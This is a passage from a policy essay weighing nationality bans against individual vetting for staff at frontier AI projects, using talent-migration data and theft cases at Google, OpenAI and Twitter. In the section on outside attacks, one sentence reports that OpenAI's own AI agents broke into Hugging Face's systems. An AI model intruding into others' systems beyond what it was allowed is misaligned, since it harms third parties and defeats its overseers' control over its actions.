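Even that calculation leaves out costs that build up over time. Few people would move to another country because of a two-week interruption, and researchers who expect the bar to end can write up old results or work on something else in the meantime. The damage from the American immigration quotas of the 1920s took at least six years to become clear in patent records. A two-week bar also gives a company no reason to hire replacements, so the episode doesn't show how easily Anthropic could have found them.

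In other ways the June order was harsher than a planned rule would be. With months to prepare, a company could apply for licences and divide its work so that foreign staff did not need the restricted models. It could also sort employees by nationality from personnel records, much more easily than it could sort customers. The worldwide shutdown resulted from short notice and anonymous customers, and a rule that covered only staff would not cause one.

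The episode is better evidence of how the government acts than of how a nationality rule affects research. The department imposed the rule on one company in an evening, without consulting other agencies, and withdrew it after private negotiations. A foreign researcher choosing between an American lab and one in London now has to consider that this could happen again. The American quotas deterred many students and professors whom the law exempted, so this rule may also keep some researchers away even though it no longer applies. Any such effect would appear first in doctoral applications and job acceptances from 2027.

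## Where would excluded researchers go?

The harm from a citizenship rule depends partly on what the excluded researchers do next. Some would take other AI work in the United States, some would move to an allied country, and some would join a rival project, most likely in China. Judging by past behaviour, most would stay, but in those years staying did not mean giving up work on frontier models, so more would probably leave under a formal bar. How much their leaving matters depends on whether the aim is to stay ahead of China or to make AI safe wherever people build it.

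### The Carnegie follow-up

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people of Chinese origin at US institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. Sampling error alone means the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company employees were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. A nationality rule that covered only frontier projects would therefore leave many of these people in their jobs. Universities and ordinary technology companies could also hire some of the researchers it excluded.

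The ten who went to China were influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models, and many American start-ups build on them. Counting Yang as one researcher in a hundred probably understates what the United States lost.

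### Why a formal bar could change the pattern

Most of these researchers stayed despite considerable pressure to leave. The US government discussed banning all Chinese students in the years after 2018, visa renewals took months, and several researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had searched their own or their colleagues' devices. But none of this took away their jobs. A researcher at Google who felt unwelcome in 2021 could still train large models there, and if she left the United States she would have had to give up that work or find its equivalent in China. Under a ban on Chinese nationals, she would lose the work even if she stayed.

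China also had much less to offer researchers in 2019. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that five or ten years earlier anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but by 2025 China had many such jobs. Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's 2026 study, said that pay there had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

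Immigration status would also affect the decision. About half of the researchers whom a ban on Chinese nationals would exclude hold green cards and could take almost any other job in the country. The other half are on temporary visas and would have to leave unless another employer sponsored them quickly. The people in Carnegie's sample had been in the United States since at least 2019, so by 2025 many had had time to move off temporary visas.

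Some excluded researchers would still have reasons to stay in the United States, such as children in school and a mortgage in California. China's travel controls also make it harder for researchers who return there to leave again. The American immigration quotas of the 1920s drove few settled scientists away, though the quotas did not take away their jobs.

### Higher rates of return since 2019

The share of foreign-trained Chinese authors who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. VnEconomy attributes the increase to Chinese policies that offer returnees competitive salaries, research funding and help with housing.

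Carnegie's 10% and The Economist's 28% can both be right if the people who had settled by 2019 mostly stayed and more of the recent graduates went home. Carnegie followed the same people for six years, while The Economist compared authors at two conferences, and the later group includes many who graduated after 2019. The Economist's figure also covers graduates of British and other foreign universities, and it counts only returnees who still publish at NeurIPS. A frontier project could reasonably use 10% as a guide to its long-settled staff and 28% as a guide to its newest, but both figures were measured without a nationality bar in place.

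Chinese companies were recruiting these graduates at the 2025 conference in San Diego, where ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had booths, KrASIA reports. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that about 30% of the AI researchers around him went back to China. This is one person's impression, but it is close to The Economist's figure. A Chinese student at Princeton was considering ByteDance because he could "work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too".

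ByteDance also has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a researcher excluded from an American project could join a Chinese company without moving. A count of people leaving the country would not include that researcher.

Counts of departures also leave out people who never come. Sheehan and Zhuang worry about this more than about researchers returning to China, since the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China has doubled since 2019. A student in Beijing who hears that American frontier projects do not hire Chinese citizens has less reason to apply to an American doctoral programme.

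### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek offers evidence on how much a rival depends on people who trained in America. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the 356 people credited on its seven foundational papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

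Of the 126 others, 80 had held an affiliation in the United States, and most of them now work in China. These 80 were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, though a few famous authors can greatly raise an average. Length of stay made no clear difference. Most of the 13 authors who had spent five or more years in the United States also went back, but 13 is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

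The first edition of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* looked at five papers and found that 24% of contributors had US ties. Of those, 63% had spent only one year in the country. Many were probably visiting students or short-term researchers, and a frontier project's hiring rule would have made no difference to people who were never going to work at one.

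Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart started from the staff and collaborators of a Chinese company, so this figure doesn't measure the chance that a Chinese researcher will leave the United States. Someone who went from Tsinghua to Stanford to Google and stayed there could appear in Carnegie's sample but would be very unlikely to appear in theirs. Carnegie's sample has the opposite bias because it started with people who were in the United States.

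The 31 people who worked on all seven papers had more foreign experience than the rest, and only ten of them had worked solely in China. The Economist found that R1's core contributors had no foreign degrees. Both findings could be true, because the two groups may not be the same people and a foreign affiliation can come from a research visit rather than a degree.

DeepSeek therefore did not need a wave of returnees to build competitive models, but returnees might still help it. Of the roughly 3,000 leading researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2025, about 2,000 were not US citizens, if the starting case is right. If a tenth of those 2,000 went to China, the group would be more than half the size of DeepSeek's author list. Most of the 2,000 are students, professors or employees outside the frontier companies, so a rule that covered only frontier projects would push out far fewer.

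### Departures over perceived hostility

Researchers may also leave a company because they feel unwelcome, before any rule requires it. The best-documented case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to resign to the company's "anti-china statements", particularly a September 2025 announcement that described China as an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the description too. The other 60% involved internal matters he said he could not discuss.

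A researcher who resigned from Anthropic joined Google DeepMind ten days later, so the American industry kept him. Another researcher of the same name, who left OpenAI at around the same time, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. News reports sometimes confuse the two, which matters here because only the second moved from an American company to a Chinese one.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its video model Sora, said on a podcast that Anthropic did not like to hire Chinese people and that OpenAI had far more of them. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to VietTimes, which was relaying a report in the South China Morning Post. Xiang Ligang, who runs a Chinese telecommunications news site, called the remark DePue's personal opinion and warned that any company that rejected people for political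 reasons would weaken itself.

There is some evidence against the claim:

- Several graduates of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, joined Anthropic in 2026, according to a Chinese technology outlet that VietTimes cites.
- Moonshot's former head of developer relations announced in late November that he had joined Anthropic in a similar role, as Lianhe Zaobao's *Kimi前工程师唐飞虎因争议言论离职 转投Anthropic* reports.
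- The Pentagon had complained in March that Anthropic employed people from China, which is hard to square with a company that refuses to.
- An opinion article in Chinese state media, Global Times' *Anthropic rings the bell*, counted Chinese researchers among Anthropic's key contributors, even as it complained that there were none among the founders at the company's stock-market debut.

These examples show that Anthropic hires Chinese people, but not that it hires as many as its competitors do or that Chinese applicants have an equal chance. DePue gave no figures, and he came from a rival company. Testing his claim would require comparing applicants and hires at both companies by citizenship and type of job, and neither company has published those data. The claim could discourage applicants whether or not it is true.

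American statements about China also shape opinion among researchers who have never worked in the United States. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He objects to concentrated power rather than to hiring, so a friendlier recruitment policy might not win him over, but a joint project would need to attract people who share his view.

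The number of researchers who leave because of such feelings is hard to estimate. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In Sheehan and Zhuang's own sample, which is a different group, only 13% left for other countries in six years. Many people who resent their treatment apparently stay, at least while they can keep their jobs.

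### When a lost researcher counts twice

The argument that exclusion helps a rival depends on seeing AI development as a contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the premise that states try to preserve their power relative to one another. On that view, the gap between the two sides is what matters.

Suppose an American and a Chinese project each have 100 equally productive researchers, and the American project excludes one of its alignment researchers. The American project falls one researcher behind (99 to 100) if she leaves AI altogether, and two behind (99 to 101) if she joins the Chinese project. The last column of the table shows the effect on the world's total alignment research, assuming she continues the same work wherever she goes.

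| Where she goes | American project | Chinese project | Change in the American lead | Change in alignment research worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Other alignment work in the US | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Allied country | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Chinese project | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The middle two rows could represent smaller losses. If she moves to another American frontier company without such a rule, as Yao in effect did, the country's lead does not change. If she moves to London, an American project loses one person, but an alliance with Britain loses nothing.

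The same arithmetic applies to a ban on Chinese nationals that removes 23 of 100 researchers, as in the starting case. If a share r of them join the rival, the American project falls behind by 23 × (1 + r). At 10%, Carnegie's figure, the gap is about 25 researchers. It is 29 at The Economist's 28%, 35 if half of them go, and 46 if all do, with half of that last gap coming from the work the American project loses. The double-counting argument strengthens the case against a nationality rule, but at realistic rates of departure, the rival's gain adds much less than a doubling of the loss.

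When a US-trained scientist emigrates, the destination country gains less from their published work than the United States loses. Shvadron and colleagues measured which countries' patents cite the work of US-trained scientists. American patent owners make about 70% of the citations to work that emigrants published before they left, and about 50% of those to work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rises from about 2% to 10%. The gap between the two countries' shares therefore narrows by about 28 percentage points, which is 1.4 times the American loss rather than twice. The United States also keeps most of the benefit, since it still accounts for about half of the citations.

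But frontier companies get much less of this protection. Yao remarked that core research no longer appears in papers, so a competitor benefits from it mainly by hiring the people who do it. A researcher who knows how an American company trains its models could be worth more to a rival than an ordinary recruit, which would push the multiplier above two.

If the aim is progress on alignment anywhere in the world, the fourth row of the table is no worse than the second. A researcher who develops a reliable test for deception in AI models at a Beijing laboratory helps everyone if she publishes it. She may also make Chinese models safer, which would benefit people outside China if those models could cause harm abroad. An American project with only this aim would worry less about which country she went to than about whether she could still do the work.

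In practice she might not be able to, because China has few full-time jobs in AI safety and a Chinese company might put her to work on making its models more capable. In that case the world would lose an alignment researcher and the rival would gain a capability researcher. If half of those who went to China changed jobs like this, half of the group's alignment work would disappear. Those who moved to London would find more openings but lose access to the American project's unreleased models.

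Someone who cares only about safety could also want the American project to keep its lead. If that project is the first to build a dangerous system, alignment work done inside it may matter more than work done elsewhere, and a larger lead could give it time to slow down and test. On this view, there is reason to count a defector twice, once as a loss to the project and once as a gain to its rival. That reason is weaker for someone who thinks a lead mostly encourages the rival to hurry, and who would therefore care more about keeping alignment researchers employed somewhere.

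## How much theft would a nationality rule prevent, and could individual vetting do as well?

A ban on Chinese nationals would probably prevent some thefts that vetting would miss, mainly where a government pressured an employee after the project hired her. It would do nothing about US citizens who leak, nationals of countries not on the list, or remote intruders. Vetting that covers everyone and continues after hiring could plausibly prevent about as much theft, and the project would lose far fewer researchers. Both judgements are uncertain because nobody knows how often people steal AI secrets.

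### The case for exclusion

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The eleven senators who called for a ban at the national laboratories argued that Chinese security laws bind every Chinese citizen in this way. On that reading, a Chinese researcher in California could be ordered to spy even if she had no wish to, and a green card would not exempt her.

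The senators also pointed to Beijing's intimidation of people overseas, according to *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), which relays a report in The Epoch Times. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, has repeatedly ranked China among the governments that do this most aggressively. In 2022 the Justice Department revealed a plot by operatives acting for the Chinese government to stalk and harass dissidents in the United States, according to The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom's reach in US*. Chinese officials can pressure a researcher by threatening parents who live in China. Beijing already makes the families of some AI executives ask permission to travel, so officials clearly regard relatives as a means of control.

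Timing is the hardest part of this argument to answer. Vetters look for evidence of things that have already happened, such as debts, undisclosed jobs or suspicious travel. The hypothetical researcher from Chengdu could pass every check in 2019 and receive a phone call about her father in 2021. Her record would not have predicted the call, because she had done nothing wrong before it. A nationality rule would have excluded her from the start, so no one would have needed to predict the call.

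A nationality rule is also easy to apply, because checking a passport takes a minute and needs no judgement about character. The senators doubted that the Energy Department could properly investigate thousands of Chinese nationals, particularly as China increasingly hides or plays down people's links to the Communist Party.

Finally, a theft can do lasting harm, because a company cannot take back a copied model. If the copy let a rival catch up, or let someone remove the safeguards, one dishonest employee could harm the project more than losing a hundred honest ones would. The thief might not even need the model. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that foreign governments could gain from learning what a company is working on and who its partners are.

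These arguments support some kind of scrutiny, but most of them do not depend on citizenship. When the researcher from Chengdu naturalises in 2025, her legal duty ends, because China does not let its citizens keep their nationality when they acquire another. But her father still lives in China, and officials can pressure her by threatening him, with little need for a legal duty. All four nationality rules would admit her anyway. They would all bar a Chinese citizen on a work visa whose whole family had moved to Canada, though Beijing would have much less leverage over him.

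Supporters of a ban could point out that a project can bar Chinese nationals and also investigate everyone else's relatives. The question is then how much the ban adds to good vetting.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from an American company is Linwei Ding's. He came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and received a green card in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He remained a Chinese national. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied Google's confidential files about the chips and software it uses to train large AI models. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the jury found he had taken more than 2,000 pages.

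That year a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company in China. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technology experts from abroad.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of that proof (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google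 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case gives some support to the argument for exclusion, because a Chinese national took AI secrets while building a business in China. It gives much less support to the claim about legal duties and threatened relatives, because prosecutors described a job offer and a start-up of his own, which are ordinary motives for stealing from an employer. Google's loss could be the same whether the motive was ambition or coercion, but screening is more likely to find an undisclosed company than a threat made over the phone.

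### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026, after OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The only charge, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

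Prosecutors say that one of the Saudi engineer's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative there, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But in November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A few days later they said that he had probably captured trade secrets. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse said when he granted bail, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, with a hearing due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke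 Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

Alfozan's lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and held a green card since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune article. His US citizenship interview was due on 6 November, four weeks after his arrest. His first degree is from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), so a talent count that defines origin by first degree would class him as American.

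### Which rules would have stopped these people?

A Saudi spying case at Twitter is a useful comparison, though it did not involve AI. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former employees with spying on critics of the Saudi government. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had obtained data from more than 6,000 accounts, and he left the country in December 2015 after Twitter confronted him. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, had allegedly received more than $300,000 and an expensive watch, according to RTV SLO's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*. A jury convicted him in 2022.

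The table applies the four nationality rules to each person's status at the time of the actual or alleged conduct. It uses the GATE Act's list of rivals, which includes China but not Saudi Arabia.

| | Ding (Google) | Alfozan (OpenAI) | Alzabarah (Twitter) | Abouammo (Twitter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Chinese citizen, green card | Saudi citizen, green card | Saudi citizen | US citizen |
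| Result in court | Guilty of trade-secret theft | Awaiting trial | Never tried | Guilty |
| 1. US citizens only | Barred | Barred | Barred | Admitted |
| 2. US persons only | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted if he had a green card | Admitted |
| 3. US and allied citizens | Barred | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Admitted |
| 4. All but named rivals | Barred | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

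The US-persons rule does worst, though it is the closest to existing export law. It would have kept Ding out of Google in 2019 but admitted him from 2021, a year before he began copying files. Under this rule, both AI companies would have cleared the employee in question at the relevant time.

The ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped only Ding. The citizens-only rule would have stopped three of the four, but if Alfozan's interview had gone well, he might have been a citizen within months. The effect of the allied rule would depend on diplomacy, since a government might well add Saudi Arabia, a close American partner, to a list of friendly states. Saudi Arabia has also put pressure on people in the United States. In 2022 prosecutors arrested a Saudi graduate student in Mississippi on suspicion of threatening Saudi critics online.

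A foreign government can recruit both citizens and non-citizens, as the Saudis allegedly did at Twitter. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, held British citizenship when he passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Four selected cases cannot show how often citizens and non-citizens steal, but they do show that barring one nationality leaves other routes for theft.

### What prosecutions can show

Prosecution counts are a poor way to estimate how often each group steals, because investigators find more cases where they look harder, and under the China Initiative they focused on China. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a naturalised US citizen at MIT. Prosecutors had accused both men of hiding ties with China, not of stealing secrets. Counting these cases as thefts by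 Chinese nationals would overstate the risk from that group, because neither case led to a conviction and neither man was a Chinese national.

Other errors lead to undercounting. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, and a skilled state agent is less likely to get caught than someone whose scheme a judge calls feeble. Ding's espionage counts also failed on the question of what he knew or intended, which is hard to prove even when a government benefits.

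A fair comparison would also need the number of people of each nationality with access to the secrets. If Chinese nationals committed 30% of thefts and held 30% of the sensitive jobs, their nationality would not help a company predict who will steal. AI companies do not publish these headcounts, so any estimate of what a ban would prevent has to start from assumptions.

### How much a ban adds to vetting

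Suppose that over several years a frontier project faces 100 serious attempts at theft. Fifty come from outsiders who break into its computers and fifty from its own staff. Of the fifty insiders, 30 are Chinese nationals, and vetting would catch half of all insiders in time. These figures are guesses, but they favour the ban, because Chinese nationals make up 60% of the insiders who attempt theft but only about 23% of the staff.

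| Policy | Attempts prevented out of 100 | Prevented if the thieves' sponsors replace half of the insiders they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese nationals only | 30 | 15 |
| Vetting only | 25 | 19 |
| Both | 40 | 30 |

In the last column, a foreign government or company that loses an insider sometimes recruits a replacement whom the ban does not cover. Every replacement gets through under a ban alone, but only half do if the project also vets its staff.

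If c is the barred group's share of insider thefts and v is the share of insiders that vetting catches, the ban alone prevents a share c of insider thefts, vetting alone prevents v, and the two together prevent c + (1 − c)v. Vetting does at least as well as the ban when v is at least as large as c. In this example, vetting would have to catch 60% of insiders to match the ban without replacement, but with replacement it does better than the ban at 50%. Adding the ban to vetting prevents another 15 attempts, or about 11 with replacement, so supporters of exclusion are right that it could add some protection.

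Whether a foreign intelligence service would replace the recruits it lost to a ban depends on what limits its recruiting. If it has few Chinese nationals to approach, a ban would prevent many thefts. If it has few officers to recruit and run sources, they could approach someone else, such as a naturalised citizen or an American with debts. Commercial thieves like Ding have no such service to replace them, so a ban would prevent more of their thefts.

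Neither policy prevents any of the 50 attempts from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Mint. The agents did not need help from an employee there. If remote attacks make up more than half of the risk, every figure in the table would be smaller, and money spent on computer security would do more good than either staffing policy.

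### How likely would theft have to be?

At the starting case's 23%, a company with 500 research staff would have 115 Chinese nationals. If each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing something decisive, the chance that at least one does is about 11% a year (1 − 0.999¹¹⁵). If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one does is about 1%.

The ban would reduce output by perhaps 12%, or about a month and a half of progress each year. If it prevented all of those thefts, the benefit would outweigh that loss only if each theft would have shortened the company's lead by more than about 13 months at the higher theft rate, or more than ten years at the lower rate. If vetting would have caught half of the thieves anyway, both thresholds double.

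Someone who accepts the higher rate and expects a stolen model to erase a two-year lead could reasonably favour a ban. But there is no evidence to fix the rate within a factor of ten, and Google lost nothing close to a two-year lead through Ding's theft. The calculation also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do if its new owners were careless, which matters most for a project whose main aim is safety. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for exclusion, but it would strengthen the case for stricter security against outsiders just as much.

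### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades. These written procedures set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most employees work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

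A chip maker's plan can track who opened which file, but an AI company's plan would have to cover more, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would discourage misuse, help detect it, and give the company a record if it had to report a violation.

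Screening would be strictest for the few people who can move model weights or switch off safeguards. For them, companies could adapt the US government's guidelines for security clearances. Under these, investigators consider foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability, and employees must complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous checks. An investigator would ask an employee about her father in Chengdu regardless of whether she held a Chinese or an American passport.

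A check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found little, because prosecutors date the thefts from 2022. Continuous checks had a better chance of catching him. He visited the Chinese start-up in late 2022, was attending investor meetings by December, and kept copying files until May 2023. But he concealed both companies from Google, so a questionnaire alone would have failed, and Google would have needed its own information about his travel or business interests. Even a check that caught him in late 2022 would have come about half a year after he began copying files.

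Alfozan's contacts were much more visible. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that he hosted a round table in September 2026 that the Saudi communications minister attended, and that the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. A contacts review would have found this easily, but the reviewer would then have had to tell a useful contact from a dangerous one. OpenAI was dealing with the same ministry, whose officials were due at its offices that month, and might have valued an employee with good connections. A court has yet to decide whether Alfozan's contacts had anything to do with the recordings.

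### Where vetting falls short

Grading scrutiny by access to models could also miss people like these two. Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team, and the company found no sign that he had accessed the weights. Ding took designs for data centres. If a company reserved its closest checks for people who handle weights, both might have received fairly light ones. The company would have to extend the stricter tiers to training infrastructure and to meetings where executives discuss strategy, and each extension would mean investigating more employees.

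California's rules for outside investigations are another obstacle, because they require disclosure and the candidate's written authorisation. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override these provisions for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged. Until it does, companies will depend on the government's largely untested offer to help with vetting.

Vetting also cannot overcome the arms regulations' policy of denial for Chinese nationals, because a company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as commercial technology or as arms data. For this reason, Khawam and Schnabel's proposal, the leading alternative to a nationality rule, would still keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related evaluations.

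Vetting could also become a nationality rule in practice. The arms regulations treat continuing contact with a country's nationals as a warning sign, and almost anyone with parents in China has such contact. If reviewers rejected everyone who had it, they would exclude most of the people a ban would, along with many naturalised citizens. The investigations after 2018 frightened scientists whom no rule barred, and vetting could do the same unless reviewers weighed what a contact involved and let people challenge decisions.

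The quality of vetting would also vary between companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found wider gaps where verification or enforcement was weak. One of their four options for AI leaves companies to regulate themselves with government help, including wider access to official vetting programmes. They rate it low on both security and likely compliance. Their strongest option, government-enforced standards, would cost the industry most. A citizenship rule is easier to audit, because checking passports takes less judgement than deciding whether an investigation was thorough.

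Coercion after hiring remains the weakest point of individual vetting. Continuous checks might detect a sudden trip or an unexplained payment, but a threat to someone's family may leave no trace. Companies could reduce the danger by making it safe to report an approach. An employee who expects to lose her job for mentioning a call from Chinese officials has a strong reason to stay silent, and a company that bars Chinese nationals gives its naturalised staff the same reason. Limits on copying also help because they restrict what an employee under pressure can hand over.

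### What access does alignment research need?

How much a project loses by restricting alignment researchers' access depends on what their work requires. Some of it requires nothing secret, and some requires an unreleased model but not the ability to take a copy of it. The table sorts the main kinds of work, extending Khawam and Schnabel's tiers to tasks they do not discuss.

| Alignment work | Access it needs | Suggested scrutiny |
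|---|---|---|
| Developing methods on small or openly released models | None to company secrets | Immigration status and watch lists |
| Testing how an unreleased model behaves | Asking it questions, often without safeguards | Review of foreign contacts |
| Testing for weapons-related knowledge | Asking it questions designed to draw out dangerous answers | Review of contacts; Chinese nationals probably excluded |
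| Reading the transcripts that monitors flag | Internal records, which may contain company secrets | Review of foreign contacts |
| Studying an unreleased model's internal workings | Running experiments on its weights | Review of contacts, or more if the researcher could copy the weights |
| Changing how a frontier model is trained | Training methods and often the weights | Close to a clearance investigation |

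The first row covers work that an excluded researcher could still do at a university, such as fixing known faults in small models. She could also propose training methods for the project's staff to try on the frontier model, but if one failed, she would not learn why.

A broad rule does the most harm in the middle rows. Someone who tests a new model for deception does not need its weights on her own computer or the method that produced it. A company can give her access through a system that records her questions and keeps the weights where they are. The same applies to much research on a model's internal workings, if the company provides tools that run experiments on the weights and return only the measurements. These tools cost money to build and slow some experiments, and a researcher who wants to try something they don't support will need help from someone with fuller access.

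The real conflict is in the last row. People who train a model to be honest have to change how it is trained, so they learn the methods a rival would most like to have, and they carry those methods in their heads. The table lists no way to reduce their access. Correcting faults that appear only in the most capable models also belongs in this row.

A project could therefore confine a nationality rule to the top tier. Suppose 10 of every 100 alignment posts involve training secrets or the ability to copy weights. If Chinese nationals are spread evenly across the tiers, banning them from those posts alone would affect one to three people, compared with 11 to 26 under a general ban. The project would keep most of its staff and still guard against later coercion in the posts where it could do the most damage.

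This narrower rule has drawbacks beyond the number of people it excludes. It might exclude the senior researcher who leads the training work. Junior researchers from China would be barred from the most important jobs until they naturalised, perhaps eleven years after arriving, and some would choose another employer. The rule would also have missed Ding if the top tier covered only models, and it would have missed Alfozan whatever the tier covered. A project that adopted it would still need to vet its other staff, including its US citizens.
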